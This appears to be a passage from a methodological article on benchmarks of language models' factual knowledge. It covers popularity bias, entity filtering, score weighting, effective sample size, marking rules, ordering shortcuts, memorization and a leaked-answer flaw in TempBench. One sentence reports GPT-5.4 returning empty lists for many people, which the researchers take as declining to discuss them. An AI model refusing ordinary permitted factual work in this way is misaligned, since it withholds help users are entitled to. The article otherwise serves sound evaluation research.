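Four studies found lower accuracy on questions about rarer entities. EntityQuestions (2021) and PopQA (2023) used templates to turn Wikidata facts into 24,000 and 14,000 questions, respectively. EntityQuestions mainly tested systems that search for relevant passages, while PopQA tested what language models remember. Head-to-Tail (2024) has 18,000 questions about entities in three groups, from famous ("head") to obscure ("tail"). Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues (2023) identified the entities in the training text and compared their frequency with accuracy on Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

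Newer models still have this weakness. Braslavski and colleagues asked language models to describe 3,000 rivers, disasters and car models. A program split each response into statements and checked them against Wikipedia. The table gives the share of statements for which the program found support in the entity's own article.

| Model | Popularity | Rivers | Disasters | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
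| GPT-5 | high | 74% | 88% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | medium | 63% | 85% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | low | 50% | 63% | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B | high | 58% | 72% | 53% |
| Llama 3 8B | medium | 42% | 70% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | low | 25% | 43% | 32% |

Even GPT-5 scores 14 to 25 percentage points lower on the least popular entities than on the most popular ones, and the much smaller Llama model's score drops further.

In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) found that the effect of fame depends on the model. They grouped 10,000 random Wikipedia articles by the number of facts in the matching Wikidata entry. About 62% had fewer than 20 facts, 33% had 20 to 49, and 5% had 50 or more. In June 2026, they asked three models to list everything they knew about 200 entities from each group. They measured recall, the share of facts from Wikipedia and the web that a model's list covered, and precision, the share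 of listed facts that these sources supported.

| Model | Recall: under 20 facts | 20–49 | 50 or more | Precision: under 20 facts | 20–49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% | 75.7% | 74.5% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26.4% | 27.7% | 36.2% | 51.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.5% | 5.9% | 8.1% | 51.1% | 53.3% | 54.2% |

GPT-5.4 listed a much larger share of the known facts about popular entities than about less popular ones, while its precision hardly changed. DeepSeek's recall and precision both rose with popularity, mostly between the middle and top groups. Llama's recall was so low for every group that it had little room to drop for obscure entities, so the result doesn't show that Llama has learned as much about them as about famous ones.

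The instructions may have caused part of the difference in recall. They stated that a very popular subject might have 50 to 100 facts or more, and a less popular one only 5 or 10. A model that followed them would write shorter lists for obscure entities even if it could produce more facts. When Giordano and Razniewski varied these numbers in a separate experiment, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 20.7% with the smallest ranges to 27.4% with larger ones. These results are for free recall, so they don't directly predict how often a model would answer a specific question correctly.

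The order of the entities in a question can also affect whether a model answers correctly. He and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model on facts that are true in both directions, such as marriages. In one set, one spouse had more than 100,000 mentions in Dolma and the other had fewer than 1,000. The model recognized 70.9% of these marriages when the question named the famous person first ("Is A married to B?"), but only 45.0% when it named the obscure person first. When both people were famous, the order made almost no difference.

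All the marriages in the questions were real, so a model could score well by always saying yes. But doing so would raise the scores for both orders, so it doesn't explain the 26-point gap between them. A benchmark builder who records the popularity of only one entity per question would miss this gap.

### Which entities enter the test

A random draw from a knowledge base contains few famous entities, but most benchmark builders filter out entries with too little information, which removes many of the most obscure ones. For example, Wikidata has 426,449 rivers. Braslavski and colleagues kept the 40,914 with an English Wikipedia article, then sampled from the 17,783 (about 4% of the total) whose article wasn't marked as a stub, meaning too short or incomplete.

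Giordano and Razniewski required an article of at least 2,000 characters and a Wikidata entry with at least ten facts. The split into 62%, 33% and 5% therefore describes the articles that passed their filters, not all of Wikidata. They also had Llama 4 Scout rate how informative, unambiguous and suitable each entity was, based on its name, and removed entities with low ratings. The model may have been more likely to give low ratings to entities it had never encountered.

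*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) draws new Wikidata entities for each test. It skips any entity that has fewer than three usable facts or no popularity figure, and it favours less common kinds of entity, such as paintings. ComplexTempQA used page views to shorten its list of films.

Builders have good reason to use these filters, since they can't check answers about a river with a one-sentence article. But the "long tail" in such a benchmark contains entities that are obscure by Wikipedia's standards and still have a decent article, so even a low score on it may overestimate how well a model does on entities without one.

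Templates can also favour famous entities after the entities have been selected. If a program generates one question for every stored fact, a famous entity with 80 facts gets more questions than an obscure one with 15. The builder can avoid this by generating the same number of questions for each entity.

### When the wrong answers are famous

In multiple-choice tests, the popularity of the options can also affect which one a model chooses. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, give an example in which a DeepSeek model chose the well-known Marguerite of Valois over the correct but less popular Marie de' Medici.

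To test for such a preference, they took questions from four existing benchmarks and had GPT-4o propose 20 wrong answers to each. A program then chose three of the 20 by Wikipedia page views, so that the same question appeared with either famous or obscure wrong options. The table gives accuracy on questions from MuSiQue, a multi-hop dataset.

| Model | Random wrong options | All more popular than the right answer | All less popular |
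|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

The two strongest models did about nine points worse when the wrong options were all more popular than when they were all less popular. The four smaller models did almost the same or slightly better. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some famous wrong options are easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question. This could cancel out a preference for famous names. In another version, with one very famous wrong option and two moderately famous ones, the smaller models scored 3 to 6 points lower than with random options.

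The paper puts more weight on a correlation of −0.89 between being right and choosing a popular option. This figure comes from the version in which every wrong option is more popular than the right one, so even random guessing would produce a strong negative correlation. The changes in accuracy are better evidence, and they suggest a smaller effect that varies between models.

The same problem affects the proposed correction, which lowers a model's probability for popular options. Averaged over the four benchmarks, it raised the accuracy of the model Falcon-7B from 26.5% to 76.2% on questions with only popular wrong options. But a program that always chose the least popular option would score 100% on those questions without any factual knowledge. When the right answer was the most popular option, the average gain was about two points.

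The builder of a multiple-choice benchmark can choose the wrong options so that fame doesn't give away the answer. If the right answer to a four-option question is the most popular option in a quarter of the questions, the second most popular in another quarter, and so on, a model gains nothing on average by favoring or avoiding famous names. Open questions have no listed options, but a model that guesses famous names will still be right more often if the benchmark's gold answers are mostly famous.

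### Fame, topic and data quality

Popular and obscure entities differ in more than popularity, most obviously in topic, so a gap between their scores can have other causes. GPT-5 scored 63% on both the least popular disasters and moderately popular rivers. If a benchmark's obscure entities are mostly rivers and its famous ones mostly disasters, the gap will be larger than fame alone would produce.

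Models also respond differently to some types of entity. In another test by Giordano and Razniewski, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, but for at most 16 of 100 entities in any other category. They think the model was declining to discuss people, perhaps because of its safety training. On a test with many little-known people, these refusals would look like a lack of knowledge.

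The effect of geography is harder to isolate. GPT-5 did better on rivers in the Americas (62%) than on those in Europe (45%), but worse on disasters in the Americas (66%) than on those in Europe (74%). The regional groups may have differed in their mix of popular and obscure entities. Some regions also have hardly any entries to compare. Of the 7,347 car models with an English article, only four are from African manufacturers.

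GPT-5 scored much lower in Chinese than in English, for example 38% compared with 55% on rivers. Part of this difference comes from the program that checked the answers. When Braslavski and colleagues translated statements with known labels into Chinese, the program's average score was 7.8 points below the human judgments. The Chinese test also left out entities without a Chinese article.

Data quality may be the most serious complication, because people check obscure entries less. Li's web checks showed that many obscure facts in Wikidata are hard to confirm. Suppose a model knows half of the answers about famous entities and half of those about obscure ones, but 5% of the gold answers for famous entities and 25% of those for obscure ones are wrong. If the model never matches a wrong gold answer, it scores 47.5% on the famous entities and 37.5% on the obscure ones, a ten-point gap caused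 entirely by errors in the gold answers.

In September 2025, for example, Wikidata gave the Chicago River's length as 1.6 miles, while Wikipedia gave 156 miles. A program that used Wikidata to calculate percentage errors would treat Wikipedia's figure as wrong by 9,650%, enough to distort the average error for a whole group of rivers.

Shared names, the most common problem in Li's audit, also affect obscure entities more often than famous ones. For example, English Wikipedia has eight rivers named Colorado River, and 3,293 names in the list of rivers would be ambiguous without the places added in brackets.

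Even when the facts are correct, the gap depends on the evidence used to check answers. When the program could use other Wikipedia pages besides the entity's own article, GPT-5's gap between the most and least popular entities shrank from 24 points to 13 for rivers, from 25 to 14 for disasters, and from 14 to 8 for cars. Most of the narrowing came from lower scores for famous entities, perhaps because irrelevant pages led the small model that did the checking to make errors. Each gap is therefore only an estimate of the effect of fame.

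A fairer comparison uses the same kind of fact about the same kind of entity in the same country, such as the founding years of large and small French museums. It also requires checking both groups' gold answers equally carefully. The results apply only to that kind of fact, so a builder who wants a general conclusion has to repeat the comparison for several kinds of fact.

### One set of answers, several scores

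Suppose a model correctly answers 10% of the questions about entities with few stored facts, 30% of those about the middle group and 70% of those about the top group. With the 62%, 33% and 5% split and one question per entity, its score is 19.6%:

0.62 × 10% + 0.33 × 30% + 0.05 × 70% = 19.6%

Now suppose that readers' interest is distributed very differently, with 5% going to the first group, 15% to the second and 80% to the third. Weighted by interest, the same answers give 61%:

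0.05 × 10% + 0.15 × 30% + 0.80 × 70% = 61%

If the program writes a question for every stored fact, and entities in the three groups have 15, 35 and 80 facts on average, the score is about 29%. Entities with more facts count more toward this score, though the builder may not have intended that.

Weighting can also change which model is ahead. A second model that scores 20%, 35% and 60% on the three groups gets 27% if entities count equally, compared with 19.6% for the first model. If entities are weighted by interest, the second model gets 54% and the first gets 61%. Both rankings are valid because the two weightings measure different things.

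Counting entities equally is appropriate for measuring how much of a knowledge base a model can reproduce. This matters to someone using the model to fill gaps in Wikidata, where most entries that need work are obscure. Weighting by interest better estimates how often a typical reader would get a correct answer. Someone deciding when a model should look facts up needs the separate group scores, since either average could hide the 10%.

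Page views are only a rough guide to what people ask a language model, because they count visits to whole articles. A person may ask about an obscure detail of a famous subject, and people may ask more often about things they can't easily find on Wikipedia. A company with a record of real questions could use that record to weight the benchmark questions instead.

GPT-5's score depends on how the disasters are weighted. Braslavski and colleagues divided them into three popularity groups, each with a third of all page views, so weighting the groups equally approximates readers' interest. That gives GPT-5 about 79%. The published score for the sample is 66%. Counting every disaster on the list equally would give about 64%, because nearly all of them are in the least popular group.

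### Choosing the mix in advance

The simplest remedy is to report each group separately, so that readers can apply their own weights. This works only if every group has enough questions. In a random sample of 1,000 entities with the 62/33/5 split, only 50 would come from the top group. With the accuracies above, the 61% score would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, because those 50 questions carry 80% of its weight. If the builder takes a third of the questions from each group, that margin falls to about 4 points, while the margin for the 19.6% score rises only from 2.3 points to 2.6.

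The boundaries between popularity groups are arbitrary, and different benchmarks use the same names for different things. In one study, the lowest group is entities with fewer than 20 stored facts; in another, it is the entities that together attract the last third of page views. A "tail" score from one benchmark therefore isn't comparable with one from another. Publishing each entity's popularity figure solves this, because other researchers can then regroup the results.

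The program used to build RiDiC, a dataset by Braslavski and colleagues, retrieves all members of a class from Wikidata, keeps those with a Wikipedia article, and collects page views, links, edits and other popularity measures. It then divides the entities into popularity groups and draws the requested number from each. The target for each class was 100 famous, 200 moderately popular and 700 obscure entities, spread evenly over four regions where possible.

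Popularity was so concentrated that the builders couldn't always meet the target. A third of the page views for rivers went to 81 of them, or 0.2% of those with an English article, so the dataset has only 81 famous rivers. It has only 20 famous disasters, so each one makes up 5% of that group's score. The program can't create missing entities or balance every property at once. A builder who requires equal numbers of famous disasters from every region may find that some regions have none.

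The 100/200/700 target matches neither the real proportions of entities nor readers' interest, so the total score reflects an artificial mix and is less informative than the group scores.

### Adjusting for a difficult draw

KGHaluBench deals with a narrower problem. Because its program draws new entities for every test, one model may get more obscure ones than another. Robertson and colleagues therefore estimate how difficult each draw was and adjust the score:

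adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (difficulty of this test / average difficulty)

If a model scores 45% on a test that is 10% more difficult than average, its adjusted score is 49.5%. The difficulty of a question comes from the popularity of its entity and the kinds of fact it asks for, such as an album's artist or its record label:

difficulty = 1 / (1 + e^−*α*(*Q* − *P*))

Here *Q* is how hard the requested kinds of fact usually are, *P* is the entity's popularity, and *α* controls how sharply the difficulty changes. *P* combines page views, links, stored facts and four other counts. Robertson and colleagues set the weights using the answers of 34 models, so the formula gives more weight to counts that predict whether models know an entity.

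The adjustment had little effect. Each of 25 models took ten tests of 150 questions, and the typical spread between a model's ten scores fell from 2.57 percentage points to 2.45. The average score barely changed, from 45.30% to 45.25%. There may have been little unfairness to remove, since chance alone would produce a spread of about 2.3 percentage points if all 450 points on a test (three per question) were independent.

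The difficulty estimates were also only moderately accurate. Their Spearman correlation with the actual scores was −0.40. Multiplying the accuracy to adjust for difficulty can also produce scores above 100%. A model that scored 95% on a test 10% more difficult than average would get an adjusted score of 104.5%.

The adjustment doesn't weight entities by readers' interest, and a model that does badly on obscure entities still gets a low score if the benchmark contains many of them. The scoring also complicates comparisons between popularity groups. A model gets one of the three points for admitting that it doesn't know an entity, so a model that declined every question would score 33% before the adjustment. On very obscure entities, it could outscore a model that tries to answer and gets 20% of the facts right.

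A builder can avoid this adjustment by drawing new entities once per round of testing and giving every model in that round the same questions.

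## What does a score on such a benchmark show?

ComplexTempQA has 100,228,457 questions, about 70 times as many as the largest of the 13 other datasets with which Gruber and colleagues compare it. A score based on so many questions looks very precise. But almost all of them are comparisons, which a program can produce in huge numbers from a fairly short list of facts:

| Type | Questions | Share |
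|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 100,031,457 | 99.80% |
| Attribute | 167,877 | 0.17% |
| Counting | 29,123 | 0.03% |

A random sample of 10,000 questions would contain about 17 attribute questions and three counting questions, so its score would depend almost entirely on comparisons. Gruber and colleagues avoided this in their tests by taking equal numbers of each type.

### Fifty million questions from 10,000 dates

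A list of 10,000 dated events gives 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs. A program can turn each pair into a question about which event came first, but the gold answers all depend on the same 10,000 dates.

One wrong date appears in 9,999 of the pairs, but it reverses the gold answer only when the other event falls between the true date and the recorded one. If the events are spread evenly over the 37 years from 1987 to 2023, there are about 270 per year, so a date that is one year off reverses about 270 answers and a date ten years off reverses about 2,700.

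Comparisons are therefore less sensitive to wrong dates than direct questions are. Suppose 5% of the dates are off by one year. The gold answer is then wrong for 5% of the "When did it happen?" questions. Almost 10% of the pairs contain a wrong date, but only about 0.26% have a wrong gold answer. All of those errors are in pairs of events less than a year apart, where about 5% of the gold answers are wrong. A researcher who selects these close pairs to make the test harder therefore gets about the same error rate as with direct questions.

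### When 10,000 questions count as 917

With 10,000 independent questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about one percentage point. But generated questions are rarely independent. A model that misreads a template can fail on every question made from it, and a model that has learned the wrong date for an event can fail on many of that event's comparisons. A model may also get questions about equally famous entities right or wrong together, since Giordano and Razniewski found that some models have better recall for more famous entities.

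A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative:

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *N* is the number of questions, *m* is the number in each group, and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. *ρ* is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if a model always gets a whole group right or wrong. With 10,000 questions in groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of questions is 10,000/10.9, or about 917, and the margin of error rises to about 3.2 points.

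Adding questions to the same groups barely helps:

| Groups | Questions per group | Total questions | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 917 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 991 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 5,263 |

The effective number of questions cannot exceed the number of groups divided by *ρ*, the correlation between questions in the same group. If ComplexTempQA's roughly 35 published templates were the groups and *ρ* were 0.1, its 100 million questions would provide no more information than about 350 independent ones.

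The value 0.1 is only an example. To get a margin of error without knowing the correlation, a researcher can draw whole groups at random, with replacement, recalculate the score, and repeat both steps a thousand times. The middle 95% of those scores gives the interval. Templates should count as groups if the researcher wants to predict how a model would do on other wordings, but not if the claim is only about those 35 templates.

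Comparing two models on the same questions is easier, because questions that are hard for both don't affect the difference between their scores. The same resampling works for that difference.

### Old results that depend on the marking

Gruber and colleagues tested ten models on 12,000 questions. The models date from around 2023 and range in size from 7 billion parameters up to GPT-3.5, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. They are still a good example of how much a score depends on how the answers are marked.

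One of the measures is exact match, which requires the response to be identical to the gold answer. Another is containment, which requires the gold answer to appear somewhere in the response. The others compare words. Recall is the share of the gold answer's words that appear in the response, precision is the share of the response's words that appear in the gold answer, and F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

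When the models received only the question, none had an F1 above 8.3 out of 100. Their containment scores ranged from 49% to 64%. Falcon, a 7-billion-parameter model, had the best containment score and the worst F1, 0.6.

Long responses explain most of the contradiction. Suppose the gold answer is "9 November 1989" and a model gives the right date in a 60-word response. Recall is 100%, but precision is only 3/60, or 5%, so the F1 is 9.5%. A model that always answered correctly at this length would appear to fail almost completely.

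Gruber and colleagues then put up to three sample questions with answers in front of each question:

| Model | Samples | F1 | Exact match | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-chat 70B | 0 | 8.3 | 0.1 | 57.3 |
| Llama-chat 70B | 3 | 38.4 | 34.6 | 42.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 6.3 | 0.03 | 58.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 35.7 | 32.9 | 36.3 |

The higher F1, which they take as a sign of more accurate responses, more likely reflects that the models mainly learned from the samples to answer briefly, since containment fell by 15 points for Llama and 22 for Mistral. Brief answers bring the measures closer together, so Mistral's accuracy was probably about a third, not 6% or 58%.

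Supplying a passage from Wikipedia made little difference. Llama-chat 70B's containment score was 57.3% without a passage, 56.5% with the top search result and 58.3% with a passage selected because it contained the gold answer. When no passage contained the answer, the program used a random one. These scores are weak evidence that passages don't help. Gruber and colleagues gave no samples in this experiment, so the responses were probably still long. A passage can also contain an answer such as "3" without being about the right event, and one passage rarely gives the dates of both events in a comparison.

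### Ninety percent or one percent?

The results are most extreme on the counting questions. Mixtral, one of the larger models, gave responses that "contained" the gold answer 90.1% of the time, but its F1 was 1.17.

The 90% is far too high because containment also counts digits inside years. A response that repeats the period "between 1987 and 2007" counts as correct whenever the right answer is 0, 1, 2, 7, 8 or 9, whatever number the model gave.

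The F1 is misleading for the opposite reason. Mixtral's recall was 27.4%, so about that share of its responses had the right number as a separate word. Its precision implies that a typical response was about 46 words long. A response of that length with the right number has an F1 of only 4.3, and 27.4% of 4.3 is about 1.17. Even if every response had contained the right number, the F1 would have been below 5. Recall is the most informative of the three figures, although it also counts responses that mention the right number only in passing.

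The published tables also contradict each other. Mixtral's overall containment score was 60.2%, but its lowest score for any of the three question types was 72.1%. An average can't be lower than all of its parts, so at least one of the tables contains an error.

### Exact match, containment or a grading model

Simple marking rules fail in different ways, as these examples show:

| Gold answer | Response | Correct? | Exact match | Containment |
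|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUD | Australian dollar | yes | wrong | wrong |
| Germany | Federal Republic of Germany | yes | wrong | right |
| 18-08-1786 | 18 August 1786 | yes | wrong | wrong |
| 1 | None between 1987 and 2007 | no | wrong | right |

A language model can grade the responses instead. Zhang and colleagues did this for KGQAGen-10k, using GPT-4o-mini to review every answer that failed exact match:

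| Model | Exact match | With grading model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.4% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.3% | 54.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.9% | 11.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.9% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4o with the supporting facts | 82.5% | 84.9% |

The choice of rule reverses the order of the two Llama models, although the difference between them is small under either rule. The supporting facts also appear more useful under exact match, where they raise GPT-4o's score by 37 points, than with the grading model, where they raise it by 31. When GPT-4o is given the facts, it can copy the name that Wikidata uses, which is also the gold answer. Without them, it may give a different correct name and fail exact match. Exact match therefore tends to favour systems that read the knowledge base.

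The grading model in this setup can only raise scores, because it never reviews answers that already match. If it accepts wrong answers, nothing offsets the error.

*A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) reports a small check of automatic grading on 100 answers to questions about time. A grading model agreed with human marking on 99 of them, and containment agreed on 89. Both methods missed correct dates in an unexpected format, such as 18 August 1786 for the founding of Reykjavík. Wallat and colleagues found 20 date formats in the responses and wrote a program to recognize them.

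A grading model can also wrongly accept outdated answers. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), a paper on systems that keep facts in an external memory, reports that a small grading model occasionally accepted an answer that contained the outdated value. A separate search for the old value can flag such responses for review.

Someone who builds questions from Wikidata knows whether each answer is a date, a number or a name, and can choose a scoring rule to suit it. A program can compare dates and numbers by value and accept the alternative names that Wikidata stores for an entity, which leaves fewer cases for a grading model. Asking for a short final answer makes any of these rules more reliable.

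### Guessing the order of two events

A yes-or-no question gives a model that knows nothing a 50% chance of being right. Wallat and colleagues tested six models on the order of events from Wikipedia's year pages, the same source that ComplexTempQA uses. One example is whether Albania and Croatia joined NATO before Ecuador declared independence from Spain. Llama 3.1 8B scored about 50% at every distance between the events, and two larger models did no better. GPT-4's score depended heavily on the distance. The last column estimates how often it knew the order, assuming that it guessed at random the rest of the time:

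| Years between events | GPT-4's score | Order known |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (same year) | 53.5% | 7% |
| 1 | 56.9% | 14% |
| 5 | 64.0% | 28% |
| 10 | 70.1% | 40% |
| 30 | 79.4% | 59% |
| 100 | 86.6% | 73% |

A builder could therefore raise GPT-4's score from 54% to 87% just by choosing events further apart in time. Two random dates between 1987 and 2023 are about 12 years apart on average.

The ordering score is also a poor measure of whether a model knows the dates. Llama 3.1 gave the correct year for 53% of events in a separate test, yet it couldn't order events a century apart. The exact figures may be unreliable, because four of the six models (not including GPT-4) have identical scores for events one year apart and ten years apart, which suggests a mistake.

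Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, studied the same problem with numbers. They used Wikidata to write questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" and asked ten models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, for both the comparison and the underlying numbers. The models' numbers were in the right order more often than their direct answers were correct. The smallest models were barely above chance on the comparisons.

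To find out what else influenced the answers, Lehmann and colleagues selected pairs in which each clue pointed to the right answer exactly half the time. The order of the names had the largest effect. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger entity was in the position it chose more often. Models were also 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the more famous entity was the larger one. For the smallest models, a simple formula based on such clues predicted the answers better than the models' own numbers did.

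Larger models relied more on the numbers, especially when their numbers were accurate. Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering raised their scores by 5 to 9 points. Current frontier models may therefore depend much less on these clues, but the experiment didn't test any of them.

A benchmark builder can reduce the effect of guessing by asking each comparison question in both orders and giving credit only if both answers are right. A model that always answers "yes" then scores zero, and random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. This also removes most of the benefit of favouring the first or second name.

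### Answers that skip a step

A model can sometimes answer a question correctly without using the year it mentions. For example, it can answer "What prize did Hemingway win in 1954?" by naming his most famous prize, the Nobel. Wallat and colleagues took 3,000 questions from ArchivalQA that ended with a year and removed the year. Of the questions each model had answered correctly with the year, it still answered between 51% and 60% correctly without it.

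The models also struggled to use the same fact in reverse. When a model correctly answered a question such as which award the physicist Yoichiro Nambu received in 2008, it could give the year of the award only a third to a half of the time. A model can therefore score well on dated questions with a weak grasp of the dates. Asking each question with and without its year would show how much the year contributes to the score.

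Multi-hop questions can also have unnecessary steps. Zhang and colleagues quote one from Dynamic-KGQA: "Which American university alumnus shares the same nationality as the creator of Kryptos?" The sculptor who created Kryptos is American, so almost any American graduate is a correct answer, and a solver can name one without identifying the sculptor.

Even when each step is logically necessary, a model may have learned the final answer directly. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of language models with an index of the entities in their training text, offers some evidence of how this could happen. On PopQA, accuracy was most closely related to the number of passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer, and less closely to the subject's page views. PopQA's questions need only one hop, but the same could apply to questions that need several. If many passages mention both Tim Berners-Lee and the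 United Kingdom, a model can connect them without recalling where he was born.

Conversely, a model can answer a question wrongly even when it knows the relevant facts. Lehmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ofir Press and others in which models could answer the separate parts of a question but not combine them. A wrong answer to a two-hop question therefore doesn't show whether the model lacks a fact, or which one. Testing each hop on its own helps to distinguish a missing fact from a failure to combine facts.

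### Training on the source of the test

Most language models were trained on Wikipedia, and many were probably trained on Wikidata too. This doesn't invalidate a closed-book test of factual recall, which is meant to measure what the model learned in training. It is a problem when the score is supposed to show how well a system searches, or when the training text included the test questions themselves.

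On KGQAGen-10k, two systems that used GPT-4o to search Wikidata scored 59.9% and 60.2% when the grading model marked their answers. GPT-4o alone scored 54.2%, so the systems could have got most of their correct answers from its memory. A search system's score shows little without the same model's closed-book score for comparison.

Gashkov, Perevalov and colleagues (2025), in *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs*, looked for signs of memorization in models that translate questions into queries. For "Who developed Skype?", they first gave the models Wikidata's identifiers for Skype (Q40984) and "developer" (P178). In another version, they replaced the identifiers with arbitrary numbers and didn't mention Wikidata. Some models still wrote real Wikidata identifiers, at rates of up to 32% on the well-known benchmark QALD-9-plus.

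This is good evidence that the models had memorized parts of Wikidata's vocabulary. It doesn't show that they had seen the test questions. Gashkov and colleagues also compared QALD-9-plus with the rarely used MCWQ:

| Benchmark | Best score with real identifiers | Best score with masked identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| QALD-9-plus | 61% | 50% |
| MCWQ | 15% | 1% |

They attribute the difference between the benchmarks to memorization. They rewrote 140 of the MCWQ questions in better English, and the scores hardly improved, so awkward wording isn't the main cause. But many MCWQ questions also have more conditions, which makes the queries harder to write. A fair comparison would need a new set of questions as complex as those in QALD-9-plus.

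ComplexTempQA is public too, so newer models may have learned from its questions and answers. Rewording a sample of the questions is an easy test for memorized text. If a model does much worse on equally clear rewordings, it may have memorized the originals or adapted to their templates.

### Marking the evidence as well as the answer

A final answer can be right even if the system found it in the wrong place. Caldarini (2026), in *TempBench*, deals with this by marking the facts that a system retrieves. The benchmark appeared at CIKM, a conference on information and knowledge management, in November 2026. It has 8,710 questions based on Wikidata:

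| Hops | Point in time | Before or after | Interval | Sequence | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,349 | 1,135 | 403 | 1,113 | 4,000 |
| Two | 1,259 | 1,065 | 435 | 1,241 | 4,000 |
| Three or more | 274 | 131 | 26 | 279 | 710 |
| All | 2,882 | 2,331 | 864 | 2,633 | 8,710 |

A program wrote the questions from nine templates and stored the supporting facts with each one. It also stored misleading facts, which have the wrong object, and expired facts, which are about the wrong time. For "Who was governor of California in 2005?", they could look like this:

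| Kind | Fact | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | California's governor: Arnold Schwarzenegger | 2005 |
| Misleading | California's governor: Gray Davis | 2002 |
| Expired | California's governor: Arnold Schwarzenegger | 2008 |

A system that retrieves only the expired fact still gives the right name. Marking the answer alone would hide its mistake about the time.

Caldarini uses two measures of retrieval, TRP and CCR. TRP is the share of retrieved facts that are among the supporting facts and valid at the time in the question. CCR is 1 if the system retrieves every supporting fact, all valid at that time, and 0 otherwise. If a question has two supporting facts and a system retrieves ten facts that include both, TRP is 0.2 and CCR is 1. If the ten include only one, TRP is 0.1 and CCR is 0.

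Together, the measures can show where a search fails. On questions with three or more hops, Caldarini's own retrieval system had an average TRP of 0.203 but a CCR of only 0.014, meaning it often found part of the evidence but almost never all of it. TRP alone is easy to inflate because its average leaves out questions for which a system retrieves nothing. Caldarini therefore asks researchers to also report the share of questions for which a system retrieves any facts.

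*Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes *TDBench*, which checks whether a model's explanation refers to the right period as well as whether its answer is correct. A summary of *TDBench* reports a 21.7% drop in scores when the explanation is also marked, because models such as GPT-4o often gave the right answer with the wrong dates. *StaleBench* (2026) tests whether a system with an external memory retrieves the current value of a fact or an expired one. It uses 892 of an initial 5,839 sets of Wikidata facts, keeping only those that had exactly one value each year and changed at least once. Questions about these facts are easy to mark, but the selection leaves out messier cases, such as people with two employers.

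### A perfect score from a leaked answer

TempBench also has a serious flaw, which Caldarini documents. The answer to every interval question is a year, and the program stored that year as the time of the question. The original instructions included the stored time, so the model only had to copy the year.

A system with no retrieval had an exact-match score of 1.000 on interval questions and 0.364 overall. Interval questions make up about 10% of the benchmark. If their share of the tested questions was the same, the system scored only about 0.29 on the rest, so the leak of the time in the instructions for interval questions raised its overall score by about seven points. The leak doesn't affect the supporting facts, and leaving the time out of those instructions fixes it.

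A perfect score on one question type is a good reason to look for such a leak. Builders can also search for leaks automatically by checking whether the gold answer appears anywhere in the text the model receives, including dates and labels that aren't part of the question.

Only 71.5% of the questions have misleading facts that differ from the supporting facts, and 81.3% have expired facts that do. When Caldarini scored the expired facts for one-hop questions as if a system had retrieved them, TRP was 0.141 instead of zero. It fell to zero when she included only questions whose expired facts differed from the supporting ones. Without that restriction, a researcher could conclude that a system confuses time periods when the fault is in the data.

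The benchmark has few long questions, which limits what its scores can show about them. On questions with three or more hops, one version of Caldarini's answering system scored 5.1 points higher than another, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −4.0 to +13.8, so this could easily be due to chance.

Every fact in TempBench is tied to a single year, so a system only has to match the year to get the time right. The benchmark doesn't test whether a system can work with a term of office with a start and an end. Its questions come from nine templates, so a score doesn't show how well a system handles other wordings. People have checked only part of the test set and none of the 6,096 training questions.

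The retrieval measures may also favour one kind of search. Caldarini built the supporting facts by following short paths through the knowledge base, and every system in the paper searches in much the same way. A different system might find other facts that support the answer equally well, but TRP would count them as wrong. Caldarini has published the scoring program, so other researchers can test this by running unrelated search systems and checking the rejected evidence by hand.
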